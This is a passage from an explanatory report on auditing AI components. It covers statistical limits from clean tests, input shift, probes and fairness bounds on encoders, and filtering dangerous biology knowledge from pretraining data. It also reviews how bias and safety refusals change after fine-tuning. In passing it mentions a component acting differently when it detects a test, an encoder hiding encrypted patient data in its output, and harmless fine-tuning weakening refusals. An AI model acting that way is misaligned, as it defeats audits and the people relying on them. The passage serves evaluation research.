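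After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends calculating the expected number of failures for language models by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. A component with 3,000 clean tests could therefore fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Its actual failure rate may be far lower, but the auditor would need three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure in a million.

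The 95 per cent means that a component with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in twenty. A component that fails once in 30,000 uses would pass them all about nine times in ten. It is easy to misread the 95 per cent as the probability that this particular component is below the limit.

Engineers have used this kind of reasoning for nuclear safety systems. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how testers put the computer that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor through 5,000 simulated emergencies, to support a claim that it would fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. The paper also lists the assumptions in the relevant safety standard, IEC 61508: the tests must have the same mix of inputs as real use and be independent of each other, the testers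 must be able to recognise a failure, and there must be more than 100 tests and no failures.

A reactor's shutdown system fits these assumptions quite well. It resets after each emergency, and the right response is nearly always to shut down. If it fails a test, engineers correct the software and start the tests again from zero. With a language model, people may disagree about whether an answer was a failure, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Its developers can retrain it, but if they use the failed tests to do so, passing those tests afterward will be much weaker evidence.

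The tests may also not be independent. If the 3,000 tests are X-rays of 300 patients, and the component tends to get all of a patient's images right or all wrong, they may be worth little more than 300 tests, which would put the limit at 1 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can lead to very optimistic estimates as clean tests accumulate. Further clean tests can eventually even reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, because a very long clean run might mean that failures are rare, but it might also mean that later results largely repeat earlier ones.

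Auditors can learn more from a limited number of tests by estimating how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the usual answer is harmless. This requires many samples per question or access to the model's output probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. Using 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse. A factor of ten is a large error when deciding whether to approve a component, but an auditor could not have predicted these failures at all from 900 harmless answers. The method assumes that the questions in use come from the same source as those in the test.

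### When the host sends different inputs

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows with a simple example that measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. A program that tells cats from dogs correctly identifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86 per cent on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both results are correct, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get an accuracy of 90.7 per cent.

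The auditor can correct the limit if they know how much the inputs will change. Let t(x) be the probability of an input x in testing, u(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the component fails on it. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, then

Σ u(x) f(x) ≤ k × Σ t(x) f(x)

The left side is the failure rate in use, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in testing. The limit therefore rises from 3/n to 3k/n. With 3,000 tests, no failures and k = 20, the limit is 2 per cent, or 20,000 failures in a million uses.

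For example, suppose 1 per cent of the test X-rays came from portable machines at patients' bedsides, but the hospital wants the assistant for intensive care, where the share is 20 per cent. The assistant passed all 30 tests on bedside images, but it might still fail on as many as 10 per cent of such images in use, or 2 per cent of all images in intensive care. The other 2,970 tests provide almost no evidence about how it handles bedside images.

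Adding tests of a rare kind of event can greatly lower the limit. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 3,000 clean tests spread over five kinds of event, including only six tests of the rarest kind. If the share of that kind rises from 0.2 per cent in testing to 10.2 per cent in use, k is 51 and the limit rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent (4 per cent by an exact calculation). Adding 300 clean tests of the rare kind would reduce it to 0.22 per cent, and adding 300 of every kind would restore the original 0.1 per cent. An auditor who knows nothing about how often each kind will occur would need about 3,000 tests of every kind under their formula, or 150,000 tests for 50 kinds.

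Usually, though, nobody knows k. The auditor examines the component before the host uses it, when the hospital may not yet know what its doctors will ask. The worst input, not the average one, also determines k. Almost every X-ray or typed question is unique, so the auditor can't estimate its probability directly and has to sort inputs into kinds, assuming that those within a kind are alike. That assumption fails if errors depend on something the auditor didn't sort by, such as the make of the scanner.

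If the host sends an input that had no chance of appearing in the tests, k is infinite and the tests give no limit. This happens when an assistant tested only on adults is used with children. It also happens with Taylor's predictor, because tests of less than two weeks contain no ten-week questions. The auditor then depends entirely on an argument about transfer, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

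Small changes by the integrator can matter too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a rule for when a language model should answer or decline, calibrated to keep a measure of risk below 10 per cent. Changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning raised the risk to 20.3 per cent, while a more formal wording left it at 7.8 per cent. Recalibrating with the reasoning prompt lowered the risk to 6.7 per cent and needed only a few hundred labelled examples.

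A guarantee can also fail without an obvious drop in accuracy. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes models calibrated on one collection of network traffic to produce sets of possible labels that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. On a different collection, the sets included the right label for none of the 2,000 samples in any of the 12 comparisons. Two of the models still ranked the right label first 77 to 78 per cent of the time. Many of the sets were empty, which an operator could have noticed only by checking for it.

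The correction by k also assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) found that reweighting the test data could correct for a change in the mix of requests, though the system then answered fewer of them. Reweighting could not correct for a change in the right answers when the requests looked the same as before. A new medical guideline could cause such a change in the hospital. The component must also stay the same, so the correction no longer holds if the integrator fine-tunes it. Nor can the component behave differently when it detects a test.

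### Testing on real inputs

Testing on inputs from the host should keep k close to one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this. Before releasing a model, the company takes recent conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write its own. The company's forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave in various ways were off by a median factor of 1.5.

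That is impressive, although some errors were large. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one kind of misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common after release as they had forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded. Without those, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, but the simulation was usually better for the kinds of misbehaviour that had changed most.

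These are favourable conditions, because the old and new models served the same product. An outside auditor seldom has such data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. By the 3/n rule, a sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations. For three recent models, the forecasts were within about threefold of the real rates on average. Longer tasks and tool use are mostly missing from the old conversations, and the errors for misbehaviour connected with them were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

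The hospital can test the assistant on years of its own X-rays. But its doctors have never used the assistant, so the hospital has no record of the questions they will ask and would probably have to start with a small trial to collect some.

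## What can be certified about an unsupervised component that has no task of its own?

A small trial would give the hospital questions for testing the finished assistant but would not give the auditor a way to test the encoder alone. There is no correct representation of an X-ray to compare the encoder's output with, and a hospital has little use for the encoder's score on its training task. The maker also can't foresee whether integrators will use the encoder to draft reports, sort a waiting list or set insurance premiums.

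*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines which items on two checklists for governments buying AI experts could check. The open problems it identifies include checking a pretrained model's data with access only to the model, and certifying the uses for which a system will work well. An auditor can still test an encoder's output for particular information, calculate a limit on what any later classifier could do with that output, or control what goes into the encoder's training.

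### Testing for information

Researchers use the term "probe" for the information-extracting network that Drexler suggested in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. To find out whether the representations reveal a patient's age group, the auditor runs a few thousand X-rays from patients of known age through the frozen encoder. The auditor then trains a small classifier to predict the age group from the resulting numbers, and measures its accuracy on other patients. If the classifier beats guessing, the representations contain information about age group that a host could also use.

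The baseline accuracy that a probe has to beat may be higher than it seems. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) used a probe to predict from representations of health insurance records whether a patient was over 70. The probe was right 76.1 per cent of the time, but giving the same answer for every patient would have been right about 74 per cent of the time.

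Probes work well for confirming that an encoder keeps useful information. If a probe finds 95 per cent of small tumours, the encoder must preserve enough detail to find that many, and the hospital could build the probe into its assistant. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple or the auditor may have trained it on too few examples. An encoder could also encrypt a patient's name and write it into the last digits of its output, where no ordinary probe would find it. Drexler allows for this by limiting his suggestion to representations that are "not adversarially opaque".

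Probes also fail for more ordinary reasons. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) trained 24 classifiers on one set of representations. Some treated two groups of patients more unequally than the small neural network the researchers had used to evaluate the representations. A probe therefore gives a lower limit on what a host could extract, but an auditor needs an upper limit to rule something out.

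### A limit on every later classifier

Research on fairness has produced an upper limit of this kind. Suppose the host receives only the representation and makes a yes/no decision about each patient, such as whether to offer a follow-up scan. The limit bounds how differently the host could treat patients under and over 70. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the encoder sorts every X-ray into one of four cells and passes on only the cell.

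| Cell | Share of patients under 70 | Share of patients over 70 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Any yes/no classifier gives a yes to some set of cells S, so it selects a share P₀(S) of the younger patients and P₁(S) of the older ones. The gap between these shares is largest when S contains exactly the cells that are more common in one group. Here that is cell 1 alone, which selects 40 per cent of the younger patients and 30 per cent of the older ones. Adding cells 2 and 3 leaves the gap at 10 points, and adding cell 4 reduces it to zero.

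This largest possible gap is called the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. The shares in each group add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences must cancel, and each side is half of the total:

|P₀(S) − P₁(S)| ≤ ½ × Σ |p₀(z) − p₁(z)|

The sum runs over all possible representations z, and p₀(z) and p₁(z) are the shares of the two groups that have representation z. In the example, the limit is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. This limit applies to any classifier, however large, including one that makes some decisions at random or one whose maker wants to discriminate.

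The argument does not depend on age, so the two groups could instead be X-rays with and without a hidden mark. The limit would then restrict how strongly a host could react to the mark, which makes the result useful for security as well as fairness.

A low limit can make accurate classification impossible, though. Suppose 30 per cent of the older patients and 10 per cent of the younger ones need a follow-up scan. A perfect classifier would flag the two groups at rates 20 points apart, but a classifier using this representation can have a gap of at most 10. Its error rates in the two groups must therefore add up to at least 10 percentage points. For the same reason, an encoder that reveals nothing about age can't support an accurate test for a disease that is much more common in old age.

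### From the limit to a certificate

With only four cells, the auditor can simply count. A neural encoder produces long lists of numbers that almost never repeat, so counting is impossible. Madras and colleagues use probes instead. Any yes/no classifier can serve as a guess about the group, and the larger its gap between the groups, the more accurate the guess. If d is the total variation distance, the best possible probe is right with probability ½ + d/2, averaged equally over the two groups. In the example this is 55 per cent. However, an auditor has only the best probe found so far, which may be less accurate than the best possible one.

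The researchers trained an encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct health records, while a second network was trained to predict from its output whether a patient was over 70. The encoder was also trained to make this prediction harder. They then froze it and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient would claim for a particular group of conditions. Their encoder gave the fairest results on seven of the ten tasks, measured by the difference in error rates between the age groups. On one of them, this measure was 0.20, compared with 0.42 for a classifier trained directly on the records. By contrast, an encoder made fair only for its original task was, on average, no fairer on new tasks than one trained without regard to fairness.

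These good results on ten tasks don't guarantee anything about an eleventh. Jovanović and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every later classifier, calculated from a limited amount of real data and with no assumptions about the population. Their encoder again uses cells. It is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of simple questions and gives everyone in the same cell the same representation. They count how many members of each group fall into each cell, using data held out when building the tree, then raise every estimate enough to allow for sampling error. The resulting limit holds with 95 per cent confidence.

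In one example using health records, the researchers' own classifier had a gap of 26.2 points between age groups, and the certified limit was 39.1. None of the 24 other classifiers exceeded that limit, although the researchers had trained half of them to be as unfair as possible. The best classifiers lost at most about 1.5 points of accuracy compared with ones that used the original data. The limit was much looser on some unfamiliar tasks. In the worst case, the classifier's gap was under 20 points, while the certified limit was 73.

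A hospital could apply the same procedure to an image encoder by sorting its representations into cells and telling the host only which cell each image falls into. But the host couldn't draft a detailed report from a handful of cells, and if there were thousands, each would contain too few test patients for a tight limit. So the method suits narrow decisions far better than a general assistant, and it is probably most useful where the hospital can base one sensitive decision, such as priority on a waiting list, on a small set of cells.

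### When the guarantee lapses

The certificate applies to one fixed encoder. Fine-tuning changes which X-rays end up in which cell, so the auditor has to count again. The calculation takes seconds, but it needs a fresh sample of patients whose group the auditor knows.

It also no longer holds if the host receives anything besides the representation, even a second X-ray of the same patient. If the cells of a patient's two X-rays are independent within each age group, the same calculation over the 16 possible pairs of cells gives a limit of 17 points instead of 10. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this effect can be as large as possible. For example, suppose the encoder outputs 0 for half of each age group and 1 for the other half, and a code in the appointment record does the same. Neither number alone reveals anything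 about age. But if the two numbers agree for every younger patient and differ for every older one, a host that compares them can determine each patient's age group with certainty.

A change in the population can have the same effect. Lechner and colleagues show that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer will have almost maximally unequal selection rates in some population. They prove this by constructing a population made up only of members of one group who get a yes and members of the other who get a no. In the four-cell example, this could be a clinic where every younger patient falls into cell 1 and every older patient into cell 4. They conclude that the search for representations that guarantee fairness in all later tasks is "basically a futile effort".

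That seems too pessimistic for a hospital that knows roughly who its patients are. One of their illustrations is a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from another. A different ratio between the groups would not by itself break the limit, because the limit compares rates within each group. It breaks only if the mix of people within a group changes, and then by a limited amount. If 5 per cent of each group moved to other cells, the limit would rise from 10 points to at most 20. With cells, the hospital could monitor such changes if it records each patient's group.

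### Why equal error rates are harder to guarantee

Hospitals usually care more about whether a test makes mistakes equally often in both groups than about equal selection rates. No representation can guarantee equal error rates for several useful tasks at once. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks that have the same population but different correct answers. In at least one task, the correct answer is "yes" more often in one group than in the other. They prove that any representation that allows a perfect classifier for each task also allows classifiers with unequal error rates.

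Someone can take a classifier that works for one task and use it for another. Suppose 20 per cent of older patients and 5 per cent of younger ones have a fracture, and that pneumonia is unrelated to fractures within each group. If somebody used a perfect fracture detector to diagnose pneumonia, it would give false alarms for 20 per cent of the older patients without pneumonia but only 5 per cent of the younger ones. Any encoder good enough to find fractures makes this misuse possible.

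No sensible hospital would do that, so the result matters mainly if the auditor has to guard against malicious users. For users who only want accuracy, a more informative representation may be fairer, since a perfect classifier makes no errors in either group. *Fair Representation* (2021) also reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that a representation can still approximately satisfy conflicting definitions of fairness all at once.

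### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The limits above restrict what a host can learn about a patient or other input, but not what a component knows about the world, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Drexler's knowledge metering was meant for this problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to it on language models with 6.9 billion weights.

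The researchers first had another language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on risky areas of biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent such documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. They then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

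The strictest filter reduced scores on multiple-choice questions about these areas from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. When the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filter reduced its score from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Average scores on general tests barely changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. The multiple-choice result is hard to interpret because models can guess well from the wording. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so the researchers had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

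Low scores can also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. To compare the two possibilities, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics, to unfiltered models. They then fine-tuned both these and the filtered models on Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their scores on dangerous biology, and the filtered ones did not. Unrelated articles could hardly have taught the subject, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge. An auditor with the weights could run this test on a copy of any component, but, as with a probe, only a positive result (here, a recovered score) would be conclusive.

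The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. But they could still use the information when researchers included it in the prompt. A host that can search the web or a store of documents can therefore supply what the filter removed. In the hospital, the memory of past cases could supply it to the language model.

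Filtering training data seems to keep facts out of a model but not tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document. If so, an auditor can't use a clean training set as evidence that a component is well behaved.

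### Later tests of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights while trying to keep the rest of biology. They tested filtering individual tokens and filtering whole documents. Their largest model trained on token-filtered text was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Stray phrases can matter, and they note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from the few French phrases in its English training data.

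Their results improved with size, which is encouraging because real components are usually larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in encoders trained without labels, so it is the closest test to the hospital's case. These encoders learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and tested encoders with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The larger encoders lost more of their ability with viral proteins and almost none with other proteins.

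But the encoders kept a good deal of ability with proteins they had never seen. The researchers trained probes on the frozen encoders to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. For viral proteins, filtering reduced the probes' precision by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest encoders. The loss in predicting the effects of mutations was concentrated in one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza. So an auditor who confirms that the data contained no influenza proteins learns very little about how well the encoder handles them.

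Permitted data can also restore part of what the filter removed. Fine-tuning the largest filtered encoder on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered encoder on viral proteins, though the unfiltered encoder also improved and stayed ahead. Drexler stressed this problem of inference. An integrator's harmless-looking update could therefore weaken the evidence from a clean training set.

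Anyone with the missing data can undo the filter cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest encoder's performance with less than $80 of computing, and estimate that one retraining run in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable data would be harder to obtain than the computing, since the benchmarks and datasets they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is reasonable for dangerous biology, but most protein sequences are public.

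In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made retraining harder by adding pretraining steps that actively suppress medical knowledge. With suppression, their model with one billion weights needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. This is better protection, but an auditor can no longer take slow relearning as a sign that the model never encountered the material, because suppression may have caused it.

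Everything so far assumes that the filter finds the right documents. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test set, but that set came mostly from scientific papers, and the same facts might also appear in a lecture or a news story. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at this scale the critical challenge for filtering. It discusses an alternative in which training confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights, which the developer then deletes. Earlier work suggests that this can succeed even if the labels identify only half of the harmful examples.

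The auditor also has to know what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A hospital could examine the list of public X-ray collections used to train its encoder, but for a rented language model it would probably have only the developer's statement that the data was filtered.

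## Does an audit of a pretrained component predict its behaviour after transfer?

Even a complete record of the training data would describe a component only as its maker left it. The hospital will then fine-tune it, add an adapter, write instructions for it or train other parts around it. The auditor is therefore in a situation Taylor described, where nobody can yet test the behaviour that matters, but it may resemble behaviour that people can test.

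Social bias is the best-studied case, because researchers can measure it both in a pretrained model and in the finished system. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the theory that stereotypes absorbed in pretraining cause harm in particular tasks after fine-tuning. If the theory were true, an auditor could measure bias once, in the component, and expect the result to hold for every host. The early experiments, from 2020 to 2023, used models that are tiny by today's standards, but later work has mostly refined their findings.

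### Removing bias before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues measured how strongly RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, associated each of 28 occupations with "she" or "he" in short sentences such as "she is a nurse". They then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and compared its success on biographies that had originally used "she" with its success on those that had used "he".

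Reducing the first bias hardly affected the second. The researchers found the directions in RoBERTa's word representations that carried the association and subtracted them. No matter how much they subtracted, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". When they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, the pattern of bias across occupations stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). Random weights contain no stereotypes, so that network must have learned them from the biographies.

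An auditor could still have made a fair prediction. Before any intervention, the correlation between bias in the pretrained model and bias in the fine-tuned one was 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 in a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, where the bias concerned words such as "gay" and "Muslim". Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to stereotypes shared by the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. The prediction therefore depended mainly on both sets of text coming from the same culture, and it could fail for an integrator with unusual data.

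Pretraining made bias harder to remove afterwards. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation had almost no effect. In the Wikipedia task, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned one of the groups. This eliminated the old pattern of bias in a network without pretraining, but the pretrained model's bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with the old pattern. The pretrained model already associated "gay" with insults, and the new data contained nothing to correct this.

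Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*) had more success with a different intervention. They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words that name groups, then fine-tuned it on new posts without the penalty. When the new posts came from the same collection, a measure of how much false alarms differed between groups was 10.0, compared with 21.5 for a model without the earlier training. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning reduced it to 4.8. When the new posts came from a different website, the earlier training helped less, reducing the measure from 20.0 to 12.2.

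The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues trained the whole network on a task close to the final one, whereas Steed and colleagues edited its word representations. But the benefit Jin and colleagues found didn't extend to every task. When they moved from predicting occupations to working out whom a pronoun refers to, the debiased model was slightly more biased than one with no intermediate training. They advise integrators to measure bias again in the final task.

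### Old biases and new images

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and training a network on the result. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no square, and measured how often adding the square to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

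The square still caused errors after the researchers retrained only the last layer, and did so less often after they retrained all the layers. The number of squares in the original data affected the original network's sensitivity to the square but had no clear relation to the adapted network's. So an auditor who measured the component's bias precisely would have known there was a danger, but not how large it would be.

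A simple linear classifier shows why a bias can survive training on data that lacks it. The classifier has a list of weights w and calculates a score w·x for an input x. Training on an example with the correct answer y changes the weights by

Δw = −η × (σ(w·x) − y) × x

where η is a small step size and σ turns the score into a probability. Whatever the error, the change is a multiple of x. If a feature v has no overlap with any of the new inputs, meaning that v·x = 0 for all of them, then v·w never changes. Suppose an encoder's maker trained it on X-rays in which the letter P in the corner marked a portable machine, and it came to associate that letter with severe illness. If the hospital fine-tunes it on images without the letter, nothing in the training corrects the association. In a deep network the separation is less clean, but the experiments point the same way.

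Salman and colleagues got similar results with ordinary features. They pretrained a network on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on pictures with no people. Afterwards, the presence of a person still affected whether the network classified an image as a dog or a cat, even when they had retrained all the layers. They also found biases they had not planted. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet data and fine-tuned on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset reacted to a yellow circle that resembled a tennis ball, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10, which has no category for tennis balls, did not.

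A year later, Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a network to tell men from women, fine-tuned it to recognise each of 11 facial features from 1,024 images, and compared it with less biased networks. The gendered pretraining affected the final bias for four of the features, including bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. Pretraining mattered more when the feature was strongly correlated with gender, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new images. The difference disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

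They then changed the new data slightly. One of their encoders, MoCo, had learned without labels, like the hospital's. When women made up 20 per cent of the people with eyebags in the new data, the fine-tuned encoder's rate of false alarms differed by 46 percentage points between women and men. Raising the women's share to 30 per cent reduced the difference to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40 per cent reduced it to 5 points with a small loss of accuracy. Giving more weight to existing images instead of collecting new ones also reduced the difference, but by less.

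### How much frozen layers explain

Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they suggest that the disagreement arose because Salman and colleagues froze most of theirs. This is partly right. In the clearest comparison, Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly across all the categories in the new data, so that it no longer predicted the category. The square kept some of its effect when most layers were frozen and lost it when all could change. But freezing can't explain the dog-and-cat bias, which survived full retraining. It also matters whether the new data contains anything that contradicts the bias.

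| New training data | Most layers frozen | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No examples of the biased feature | Bias persists (Salman and colleagues) | Bias persists, more weakly for the yellow square (Salman and colleagues); so does bias about groups named in comments (Steed and colleagues) |
| Examples that contradict the bias | Bias partly persists (Salman and colleagues) | The square loses its effect (Salman and colleagues); the gender gap shrinks (Wang and Russakovsky) |

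The balanced biographies don't fit this table, since equal numbers of "he" and "she" should have contradicted the stereotype. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing the pronouns doesn't change the sentences around them. A biography can suggest a person's gender in many other ways.

The amount of new data matters too. Wang and Russakovsky cite experiments in which other researchers overcame a similar bias by retraining only the last layer, but with about 130,000 images instead of 1,024.

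Freezing a component does not reliably preserve a good audit result either. Jin and colleagues froze their debiased encoders and trained only a new final layer. Compared with full fine-tuning, this reduced bias in one transfer and increased it in two, even though the audited representation was unchanged in all three. They suspect that a frozen encoder gives the host less to work with, so the host relies on simple but misleading clues.

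### Newer evidence from larger models

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, repeated the basic experiment of Steed and colleagues on three modern language models and mostly got the opposite result. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In the eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1, this reduced the average gap between the two probabilities from 56 to 6 percentage points. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's employment, income and credit risk. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, and accuracy did not change significantly.

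However, many of the improvements were small, and some of the exceptions were large. Llama's gap in error rates between women and men fell from 30 to 28 points when it predicted income but rose from 13 to 24 points when it predicted credit risk. The credit dataset was small, which may have made the result erratic, but integrators often have small datasets. A bank that chose the debiased model based on an upstream audit would have ended up with a less fair system.

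An audit predicts behaviour better if the integrator only prompts the model and doesn't change its weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion weights on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun. They measured each model's bias twice, first from the probabilities it gave to each occupation, and then from its answers when asked, with or without worked examples, whom the pronoun referred to. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model. For other kinds of bias, tested with a question-answering task, the lowest correlation in any model ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

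A high correlation means that the same occupations stay the most biased, and in the same direction, but it doesn't determine how large the bias will be. When the researchers asked the question directly, average bias fell from 22 to 10 per cent in Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, but only from 37 to 28 per cent in the version with eight billion. The effects of prompts designed to reduce bias were equally hard to predict. One method cut the smaller Llama's bias to about 6 per cent and weakened the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed at 0.93 or above in two other models. Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim that the original bias causes the later one, though correlation may be enough for an auditor who only wants a forecast.

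*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also suggests that the effects of pretraining persist after finetuning. The researchers swapped instruction data between two pretrained models and measured the resulting models' cognitive biases, systematic reasoning errors like those people make. These biases were more similar between models with the same pretraining than between models with the same instruction data.

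Image encoders joined to language models may behave differently. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that social bias in such encoders did not carry over consistently to the combined model. It suggests that this is because developers train the connector to suit a frozen language model, which therefore receives increasingly similar representations from different encoders. The representations did become more similar in the experiment, but that doesn't prove this was the cause. If the explanation is right, a hospital that chooses the less biased of two encoders may gain little once it has trained the connector.

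### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and an auditor can easily check whether a model does. But fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model by training adapters on two general question-and-answer datasets, leaving out anything related to safety. When tested on 440 unsafe requests, both models fulfilled substantially more of them after fine-tuning on either dataset.

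The new content in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it stayed much closer to its original behaviour. GPT-4o-mini, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, became less willing to fulfil unsafe requests, perhaps because OpenAI adds protections.

The measurements were also unstable. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. With one recipe, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 73 per cent of unsafe requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A single model could also refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. One test of one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about the recipe, and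 a developer who tried several seeds could submit the best result.

A year later, the same research group found a problem with the safety measurements themselves. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on datasets with very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, sometimes answered the unsafe requests with a single letter too, and the program that judged the answers labelled many of these letters unsafe. One Qwen model's measured rate of harmful answers was 27 per cent before fine-tuning, 49 per cent after it learned to answer science questions with a single letter, and 8 per cent after it learned to solve mathematics problems in full sentences.

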